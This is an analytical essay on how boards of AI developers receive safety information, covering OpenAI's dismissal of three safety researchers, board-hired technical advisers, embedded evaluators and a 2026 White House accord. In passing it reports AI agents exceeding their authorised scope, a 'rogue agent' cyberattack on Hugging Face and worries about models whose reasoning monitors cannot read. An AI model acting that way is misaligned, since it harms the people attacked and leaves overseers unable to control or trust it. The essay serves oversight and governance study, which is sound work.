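Safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang published an open letter in October 2026 after OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

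On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who worked on METR's investigation. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

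In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being the source. They say OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while Korbak was trying to follow them, and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked for that access to end, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak believes he lost his job because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

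In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI describes "a significant breach of trust" that goes beyond what the letter covers, and denies that raising concerns played any part in the dismissals. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also claims that each of the three broke its policies more than once. OpenAI also said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company has not disclosed the specific reasons.

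Outsiders can't tell from this evidence who is right, and both sides could be partly right. People who raise valid concerns sometimes break rules, and a company can enforce a rule it usually ignores against the employees who most annoy its managers.

At least one director apparently heard one of the researchers' concerns before the dismissals. Balesni had helped write a proposal that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. The letter refers to "board members" in the plural. Balesni did not publicly name them, and they may not have been independent, since Altman is also a director. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee discussed the proposal or reviewed the dismissals.

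The researchers addressed their letter to that committee and two other oversight bodies, but OpenAI's research leaders, who are part of management, gave the public reply. They agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models' reasoning readable and embedding outside assessors. The committee could have its own lawyer read the investigation file and tell staff whether the evidence justified the dismissals. That would keep the details private and give employees a better reason to trust the result than management's word.

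Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. If he is right, the board may stop receiving warnings from people who were not involved in the dispute. Another of the researchers' fears has not come true, because OpenAI named METR among its embedded assessors in November.

The researchers also asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outsiders. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. Such a rule would prevent a researcher from sharing much of what she might want to say about unreadable models, but she would at least know the limits in advance.

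California's law might protect some of what the three did. Their jobs probably made them covered employees, and they raised concerns with people who had authority over them. But the law doesn't list METR as a recipient, and a worry about future model designs may not count as a "specific and substantial danger".

### Retaliation

Even under a strong law, an employee still has to show why her employer acted. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated to the dismissal. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed her, since employees who object to launches can also commit misconduct.

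Employees who take safety concerns to directors may be no safer from dismissal than those who raise them elsewhere. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi recalls former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to directors. A board could reduce this risk by requiring its safety committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who has made a safety complaint in the past year. A few employees might complain just to protect themselves, but the committee could still approve a dismissal for real misconduct.

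### False alarms

Many complaints will be wrong, often because the employee saw only part of what happened. A researcher may find that a safeguard is off without knowing that another team has replaced it. Directors who take every complaint as proof would waste a lot of time and could treat executives unfairly, as OpenAI's old board arguably did when it dismissed Altman without hearing his side.

Screening complaints can keep a serious one from the board. Suppose staff file 40 complaints a year and four describe a real danger. A screener passes three of those four to the board and dismisses the other 37 complaints, including the fourth. If a director reads ten of the dismissed complaints at random, she has a 27% chance of finding it. She would do better to read a one-line summary of each of the 37, which might take ten minutes, and ask for the full text of any that look serious.

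### A sympathetic director

An employee may prefer to speak to a director she trusts instead of filling in the reporting form. A conversation is quick, and the director hears the concern without a lawyer summarising it first. An outside director learned of the GPT-4 trial in India in such a conversation, and Ilya Sutskever sent his memo only to the outside directors.

An employee who takes a safety concern to a director may have less legal protection than she expects. California's list of people who can receive protected reports includes "a person with authority over the covered employee", but a single outside director usually has no authority to give staff orders. The director also can't promise to keep a serious danger secret from the rest of the board, because directors owe duties to the company. The director should tell the employee this before she gives any details.

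If the director keeps the employee's concern to herself, the rest of the board remains unaware of it. If she repeats it, the chief executive may guess who told her. She can use her right to inspect records to get around this problem. In the invented case, she could ask for a list of every safety test the company had planned for the past year and a list of every test it had run. Comparing them would show which tests were skipped, and the request wouldn't point to the researcher who had noticed.

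## Technical advisers who work for the board

Directors without technical training can compare a list of planned safety tests with a list of completed ones, but judging whether a test was any good is much harder. The people best able to explain a test are usually the ones who ran it. A technical adviser who works for the board rather than management can give directors a second opinion.

### Who hires the expert

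An expert's technical work could look much the same whoever hired her, but the results would end up in different places.

| | Board adviser | Management's consultant | Safety team's outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects her? | The committee | An executive | The safety team |
| Who decides what she examines? | The committee | The executive | The safety team |
| Who controls her fee? | The committee | The executive | The safety team, if it pays her at all |
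| Who receives her report? | Every committee member, unedited | The executive, who may summarise it for the board | The safety team, and sometimes the public |

Suppose a consultant, an evaluator and a board adviser each find that a test was too weak. Only the board adviser has to tell the directors. The consultant tells the executive, who decides whether directors need to know. The evaluator tells the safety team, which may fix the test without telling anyone else. This is useful, but it doesn't help directors judge the team.

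The company's money pays for all of this, so a safety committee needs the same control over fees that Rule 10A-3 gives audit committees.

### What an adviser would do

A board's technical adviser would start by checking that she had all the evidence. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, went to OpenAI's offices to review the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they planned to stay two days but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

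She would then check the evaluations for weaknesses, such as whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because a tool crashed, and whether the testers dropped any attempts from the total. She should read some transcripts herself, even if software helps with the rest. The Hugging Face reviewers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

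Next, she could rerun a sample of the tests, choosing the tasks herself so that nobody could hand her easy ones. Hacking tests need particular care. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. A rerun could cause the same kind of incident, so it needs at least as much isolation and monitoring as the original test.

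The adviser would also interview staff privately. In an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees show outside researchers what those researchers have missed. A tester might mention that she had wanted another week, or that a colleague had stopped working on the project in protest. The adviser can tell directors this without naming the tester, although they may guess who it was if the team is small.

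Finally, she would give the directors a page of questions before they met management. A good question, such as "How many attempts ended because the model ran out of time?", is specific enough that a vague answer stands out. She could attend the meeting and tell directors afterwards whether the answers made sense.

### A disagreement about a hacking test

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests whether a new model can break into a simulated company network. The developer's danger threshold is a 5% success rate. The model fails all 40 attempts, and the safety team reports that it is below the threshold.

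The committee's adviser objects that 40 failures are weaker evidence than they look, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail 40 times in a row about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). Lowering that chance below 5% would take 59 straight failures. She also finds that 22 of the attempts ended when the model reached its time limit. She runs 20 more attempts with four times the time limit, and the model succeeds twice.

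The safety team can reasonably reply that one of her prompts hinted at where the network was vulnerable, and that few attackers would pay for such long attempts. Two successes in 20 also don't prove much, since a model with a true success rate of 3% would do at least that well about 12% of the time.

The directors can ask both sides to write a joint page listing where they agree and disagree. Whether the hint helped is a factual question that more tests can answer. How much time to allow is a policy choice that depends on which attackers the company wants to guard against, and directors can make it without knowing how to hack a network.

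Here the committee chooses the longer limit and asks for 100 new attempts without the hint. Both sides agree beforehand how to read the result:

| Successes in 100 attempts | What they indicate | What the committee does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Good evidence that the rate is below 5% | Accepts the safety team's conclusion |
| 2 to 9 | Inconclusive | Asks management to use the stricter safeguards until it has better evidence |
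| 10 or more | Good evidence that the rate is above 5% | Treats the model as over the threshold |

Agreeing on the middle row in advance is important. If the true rate is 3%, about 80% of such tests will end in that row, and by then management will be impatient to launch.

OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released publicly. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company changed some of its methods, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. A safety committee could ask for the same kind of record whenever its adviser disagrees with the safety team. Even a committee that can't delay a launch can put the objection and management's reply in its minutes.

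### OpenAI's advisers in 2024

When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it said it would "retain and consult" outside experts to support the committee's work. It named two, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. According to Carrier Management (2024), Joyce was a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency and Carlin was a former Justice Department official.

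According to the announcement, their client was OpenAI rather than the committee. Joyce was already advising the company on security, so the committee might have been asking him about work he had influenced. The committee was also much less independent then. Its members included Altman and five of OpenAI's technical leaders, among them the heads of preparedness and security, so any advice to the full committee would have reached management at the same time. Zico Kolter, who isn't an OpenAI executive, now chairs it.

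The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. The announcement did not describe the experts' instructions or fees, or say whether they would write reports or meet directors without executives present. IT Brew's *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) noted the following week that OpenAI had not described the size or makeup of the group of outside experts.

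### Who receives the outside reviews of 2026

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack also used "external advisors", and the safety committee oversaw it, according to a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026). The spokesperson did not name the advisers or say whether they worked for the committee or for management.

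Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published METR and Redwood's separate review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after OpenAI had redacted confidential information. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to a passage quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Reuters reports that they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback but stood by their conclusions. They also acknowledged weighing the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. A board adviser would feel less of this pressure, because her report is private and management doesn't decide whether to invite her back.

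Reuters' account of the review does not mention a report to OpenAI's directors. The directors could read the public version, but they had good reason to want the redacted parts too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Altman promised the same. Two months later, the developers had made several quite different arrangements:

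| Evaluator | Developer | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The public, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | Anthropic, and the public if Anthropic approves |
| Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture | Anthropic | Not settled when Anthropic announced the partnership |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | The public, in two reports with redactions |
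| METR | OpenAI | The public, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Partly the public, but not results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR has the widest access at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Unlike those inspectors, METR's employees don't report to a regulator with legal powers.

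OpenAI's assessments are shorter and narrower. Apollo has six people at the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Checking this would be a sensible first assignment for a board adviser.

These public descriptions don't name either company's board as a recipient of the findings. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) listed the evaluators' reporting structure among the questions the pledges had left unanswered. Boards may receive the reports anyway, but the published terms don't guarantee it.

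Each contract could require the evaluator to send its unredacted report to the safety committee. This would be especially useful for Transluce's results about internal models, which the public won't see. The evaluator would still not be a board adviser, since management would have chosen it and agreed on what it could examine.

### Legal protection for relying on experts

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's advice. The director must reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence, and the expert must have been selected with reasonable care "by or on behalf of the corporation". An executive can make that selection, so the law can protect directors who rely on management's consultant as well as those who hire their own.

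In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Delaware's Supreme Court considered Disney's employment contract with Michael Ovitz, who left after little more than a year with severance worth about $140 million. Disney's board had relied on a compensation expert, Graef Crystal, who later said he wished he had made a spreadsheet of what dismissing Ovitz would cost under the contract. The court held that the stockholders had not alleged enough to overcome the directors' legal protection, even though nobody had done this calculation.

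The case shows how a board could use an adviser as cover, by hiring a respected scientist, asking her a narrow question and filing the answer. But the court explained that stockholders can defeat this protection by showing, for example, that directors didn't rely on the expert, or that an issue was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. Directors who had never asked whether anyone was monitoring the agents would get little protection from a memo approving the statistics of a hacking test.

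### Permanent staff and expert directors

An adviser brought in for one launch may not notice a gradual change over several, so boards could have permanent help instead. Nili and Kastiel (2017), in *Captured Boards*, argue for a "board suite", which would give directors their own support. At an AI developer, this could be one or two technical staff who follow every evaluation, keep a list of unanswered questions and know which outside specialist to call.

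In *Board 3.0*, Gilson and Gordon (2019) propose changing the directors themselves. They describe today's independent directors as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they explain that these directors depend on management for information from inside the company and rely heavily on its share price to judge performance. A share price reveals little about an unreleased model. Legislators have responded to past scandals by demanding more from the same boards, which Gilson and Gordon think can't keep up with the businesses they oversee. They would give public companies the option of having well-resourced directors with enough information to test management's strategy and operational skill. Using such directors to oversee safety would extend the proposal beyond its original purpose.

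Unlike an adviser, an expert director has a vote and a legal right to inspect records. Mulé and Elson (2014), in *A new kind of captured board*, argue that boards need independent directors with industry expertise because management can otherwise capture them through its superior knowledge. But Nili and Shapira (2024), in *Specialist Directors*, studied the trend of adding directors with expertise in environmental and social issues, interviewed members of nominating committees, and concluded that it doesn't necessarily improve governance. At an AI developer, a director who understands alignment may also know little about pathogens, whereas the board can use a different adviser for each danger.

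### Finding an adviser without ties

Few people can judge frontier safety tests, and many of those who can have worked for the companies that run the tests. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that other staff came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

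Having worked for an AI developer is a fairly weak reason to reject an adviser, since she may have learned there where tests go wrong. Financial interests are more worrying. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that assessors may hold shares they can't yet sell, depend on repeat contracts from one developer, or hope for a job there. METR refuses payment from the companies it evaluates, but accepts access and tokens, the units of model use for which developers normally charge.

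More than 100 researchers signed a letter in September 2026 setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, these rule out ownership or control by a frontier developer, other significant business with one, and any payment that depends on the findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so it would have trouble meeting the second condition. A safety committee could apply all three conditions to its own adviser and ask her to disclose any shares and past jobs.

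The shortage would get worse if boards required their advisers to work for only one company at a time. Reuters reports that developers have discussed imposing this rule on evaluators embedded at their companies, to protect trade secrets.

### Secrecy and access

A board adviser should be easier to trust with secrets than a public evaluator, because she doesn't publish anything. Apollo, for instance, can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An adviser could give directors the same information in confidence and say that she hadn't verified it.

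The adviser may also need material that evaluators don't get. Even METR can't see model architecture at Anthropic, and an adviser might need it to judge whether a new design will make a model's reasoning unreadable. A board has authority over management, so it can order the company to show her the architecture. If executives object that sharing it is too dangerous, the committee can have her work on the company's premises and computers.

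A standard confidentiality agreement with "the company" might let the general counsel decide whom the adviser can talk to. Her contract should instead allow her to discuss anything with any committee member and give the committee the power to waive confidentiality. Developers have discussed having their own staff observe embedded evaluators as they work, but an adviser couldn't interview a nervous employee with an observer in the room.

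### Directors who defer entirely

A board that accepts whatever its technical adviser concludes depends on the adviser instead of on management. The adviser may be wrong, and experts in this field have unusually good reasons to disagree. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested.

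Directors can reduce this risk by asking the adviser for the best argument against her view and hearing the safety team's reply before they decide. They could occasionally pay a second expert to check her work. When they choose between her opinion and the safety team's, they should write down their reason, and her recommendation is a weak reason if nobody on the committee can explain what she found.

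## How leading developers inform their boards today

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a board safety committee of outside directors, but executives supply most of what those directors read. The safety frameworks that Google, Meta and xAI published in 2025 relied more on internal councils and managers than on boards. In September 2026, each of the five companies promised that an independent committee of its board would receive reports from safety auditors, and in December they agreed on dates.

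### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter became chair of a committee of outside directors. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on its monitoring of released models, in addition to the briefings and technical reports. It also said the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, then its newest model. This suggests directors can see an assessment itself as well as a presentation about it.

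The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities in their states, so either could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California let it go ahead on terms that included these:

- The committee stays with the OpenAI Foundation, and its chair can't be a director of OpenAI Group.
- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
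- The chair can attend all meetings of the group's board and its committees, and receives the safety information that the group's directors receive.
- On safety and security, the group's directors may consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' returns.

Because the committee can intervene before a model crosses a threshold, it has good reason to ask for the model's score and how the testers got it. If it could intervene only after a model had crossed a threshold, a slide that read "below threshold" would be enough.

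Kolter has the same right to information as the group's own directors. Management can't exclude him from its discussions with them, but if it tells the directors little, he won't learn much either. He may learn more from attending the meetings than from reading the board papers. For example, he might hear that the company has promised a customer a new model by a certain date, which probably wouldn't appear in a safety report.

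Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. That confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the committee is working.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to the Wall Street Journal. Executives can cancel a launch without any pressure from directors, so the cancellation alone reveals little about Kolter's committee. It would be more informative to know whether the committee saw the test results before the executives decided, and whether anyone showed it similar results for models that OpenAI did release.

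### Anthropic's two-member committee

Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing for a public share sale disclosed that its board had a safety and risk committee. The committee's members are Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, whom KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes as a former Trump White House official. Liddell has also been finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors.

Narasimhan and Liddell both have relevant experience from outside AI. Anthropic credits Narasimhan, whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed, with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, and a drug company has to show regulators its trial evidence before it can sell a drug. Liddell knows from his finance jobs how executives prepare for an audit committee. But neither has a background in AI research, so they will probably need more help than Kolter to tell a strong capability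 evaluation from a weak one.

A committee of two is easy to convene, and its members can't assume that somebody else has read the report. However, if one member is unavailable or has a conflict of interest, only one person is left.

The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Nominating committees often recommend members for a board's other committees, so an executive may have a say in who joins the safety and risk committee.

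Nasdaq requires even controlled companies to hold regular meetings of independent directors without executives, and its guidance suggests at least two a year. Anthropic's lead independent director, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, would normally chair these meetings. Unless the directors invite someone from the safety team, they may end up discussing only the board papers they have all already read.

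### What Anthropic's policy sends to directors

Most of the material produced under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 goes to the full board. The most important item is the Risk Report, which Anthropic's specialists draft. They then ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

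The directors receive the colleagues' feedback with the report. This is probably the best feature of the process, since it lets directors see what people inside the company thought was wrong with the draft. The policy doesn't specify whether they receive the original comments or a summary. They should ask for the originals, because a summary might omit a criticism the drafters believed they had already addressed.

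Anthropic's directors read the report before any outside reviewer has commented on it. When Anthropic commissions a full external review, it sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days, so the comments could arrive 37 days after the directors got the report. Anthropic says it will try to have the reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may later require this.

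An account of how Anthropic decided to use a model internally can take much longer to appear. Suppose a Risk Report covers the company's models as of 1 January and comes out on 31 January, the last day the policy allows. If Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally on 2 January, the next report, which would review that decision, might not come out until 31 July, 210 days later. Anthropic's 30-day rule for riskier internal models could require it to publish a risk analysis sooner, but the explanation of who decided to use the model, and whether the decision still looks reasonable, could wait until July.

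Public launches don't have to wait for a Risk Report either. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that the company introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the day before it started presenting its shares to investors. The July policy did not require executives to notify the board before launching either model. They probably did so anyway, since directors of a company about to sell shares usually follow its products closely, but the board had no right to that notice.

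Directors have more control over the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Under the May 2025 version, directors had a right to hear about certain deployments before they went ahead. They have since lost that right, presumably with their own approval.

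The board also receives the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out Anthropic's safety goals. All full-time employees receive it too, so a researcher who knows that the company is falling behind on a goal can compare what directors have read with what she sees at work.

### Who checks whether Anthropic follows its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has several jobs that can conflict: approving decisions about models, interpreting the Responsible Scaling Policy when its meaning is unclear, and receiving reports that the company has broken it. The three lines model and Commitment 8 of the EU code would both divide this work between a safety function and an auditor.

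The policy partly protects against this by letting employees take a report to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. This clause doesn't mention complaints about the chief executive, who approves the same Risk Reports. In March 2026, Anthropic updated a separate policy that gives employees more channels and lets them ask informally whether something might be a breach.

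About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The policy does not name the board as a recipient. The review does not cover whether the company's safety decisions were right.

In its own procedural review in October 2024, Anthropic found, among other things, that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late. The company said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Given this context, a director could learn a lot by asking why the three-month deadline was so hard to meet. But if the review had recorded only the missed date, she might have dismissed it as trivial.

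### What the trust may see

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, according to Financial Express. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, and that the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks.

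Besides receiving Risk Reports and regular briefings, trustees can require Anthropic to arrange an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. The policy doesn't expressly give directors this power. The review can be private, which would let trustees check a sensitive claim without a public argument. Because the trust must approve the reviewers, they are fairly close to board advisers, although Anthropic selects them.

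External review becomes compulsory when two conditions are met. First, Anthropic has concluded that a model has reached its threshold for automated AI research, meaning either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. Second, the public version of the Risk Report leaves out something important to judging the risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that it does, so an executive who thinks the redactions are harmless can't overrule the trustees on that point. Anthropic still decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

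The board can change the policy that grants these rights after merely consulting the trust, so the rights are less secure than they look. The trust's best protection is its power to elect and remove a majority of directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The membership gives this view some support, since it includes a former central banker, who can tell when an institution is avoiding a question but may not know what to ask about a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities.

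The trustees can also speak publicly through the commentary that ends Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series. They could use it to say how many briefings they had received and whether the company had refused them anything.

### The two companies compared

This table covers what each company has published about keeping its directors informed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
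|---|---|---|
| Committee | Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation | Safety and risk committee |
| Members | Outside directors, with Kolter as chair | Narasimhan and Liddell |
| What directors receive | Briefings on major releases, technical assessments, results of monitoring after release, and changes to the safety framework | Risk Reports with internal feedback, the safety roadmap, and reports of possible breaches of the policy |
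| From whom | Mainly company leaders | For Risk Reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| How often | At major releases, and otherwise "regular" | Risk Reports every three to six months, and updates on possible breaches every quarter |
| Meetings without management | Possible, since no executive is a member | Possible, since no executive is a member |
| Power over releases | The committee can halt one | The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rival models |

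Anthropic's directors have a clearer idea of which documents they will get. OpenAI's committee gets its briefings at better times, because they are tied to releases, and has more power to act on what it learns. OpenAI's terms with the attorneys general are also harder to drop than a company policy. Both companies share the weakness that an executive who wants to launch a model on time helps prepare the directors to judge whether it should launch.

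### Google, Meta and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a Google model reached a threshold, a response plan went to internal bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council for approval. These bodies are part of management. The audit and compliance committee of Alphabet's board reviews the company's major risks with executives. A worrying test result could reach this committee, but probably only after an executive had decided it was a major risk.

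Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, left decisions about dangerous models to senior managers. Meta's board has an audit and risk oversight committee with a broad remit.

Meta's directors have a much stronger arrangement for privacy, which the Federal Trade Commission imposed in 2019 after accusing the company, then called Facebook, of violating an earlier privacy order. An independent board committee oversees privacy, and only a supermajority of the board can remove its members. An outside assessor reports directly to the committee every quarter. The committee also approves the company's privacy compliance officers, and only the committee, not Mark Zuckerberg, can remove them.

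Meta, which also develops frontier models, has something close to a direct reporting line for privacy. Its board could adopt most of the same arrangement for model safety by passing a resolution. Privacy is easier to audit because the assessor can compare the company's practices with a detailed legal order, but the rules on reporting and dismissal would work for either subject.

xAI's framework of August 2025 relied on "risk owners", people inside the company who are responsible for dealing with particular dangers. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose directors also have rockets and satellites to oversee. Elon Musk founded xAI and runs SpaceX, so an independent safety committee would have to exclude the person with the most influence over both.

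### The White House Accord

Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for OpenAI on 29 September 2026, and Musk signed for xAI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the six companies met members of Trump's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates, which the White House then announced.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
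|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
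| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of these groups and ensure that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord's wording on the board committee is stronger than it needed to be. In the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee is to "oversee and receive reports from" both the auditors and the teams that operate the controls. Taken literally, this means directors hear from the people who run the monitoring, not only from the chief executive. At OpenAI, directors could have learned from such a report that the company had not switched on its monitors for the hacking evaluations.

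The accord also fills a gap in the embedded evaluators' published terms, which don't list either company's board as a recipient of their findings. If OpenAI or Anthropic counts these evaluators' work towards the external assessment it promised, their reports should go to the board committee.

The phrase "receive reports" still allows an executive to edit the reports first or sit in while the auditor presents them. The accord creates a channel to directors but doesn't protect the internal team members who use it, because it doesn't give the committee control over their pay or jobs.

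The dates also leave little time, so the first committee meetings will probably deal mostly with plans. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the committee is due to meet, while Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI is supposed to take four months. The minimum standards and the committee meeting have the same deadline, so a committee that meets in mid-January may have no finished standards to apply.

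The White House said these meetings were for reviewing the company's compliance with the accord. A committee could do this in half an hour by confirming that the internal team exists and the auditor has signed a contract. It would do better to ask the team and the auditor which tests they have been unable to run and whether anyone has refused them access.

### Criticism and defence of the accord

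The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the signatories were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised them. This criticism applies best to the two companies that already had board safety committees and outside evaluators. It applies less to Google, Meta and SpaceX, where an independent committee that hears directly from safety auditors would be a substantial change from the 2025 frameworks.

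Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that the public should trust companies so much to police themselves. He points to the recent hacking incidents and expects the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society would rely on legal liability and regulation instead, because he thinks competition is pushing developers into unsafe decisions whose harms fall on the public.

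Pascal's argument also matters for boards. If directors believe a rival will launch next week, better information about their own model may only make them more uncomfortable about approving it. But Pascal is arguing that the accord is not enough, and a liability law would also work better if directors knew about the danger in time to prevent it.

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" and said the audits should give people more confidence that models will work as intended. The companies said they would carry out the audits even if the law did not require them. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that innovation includes finding ways to make models safer.

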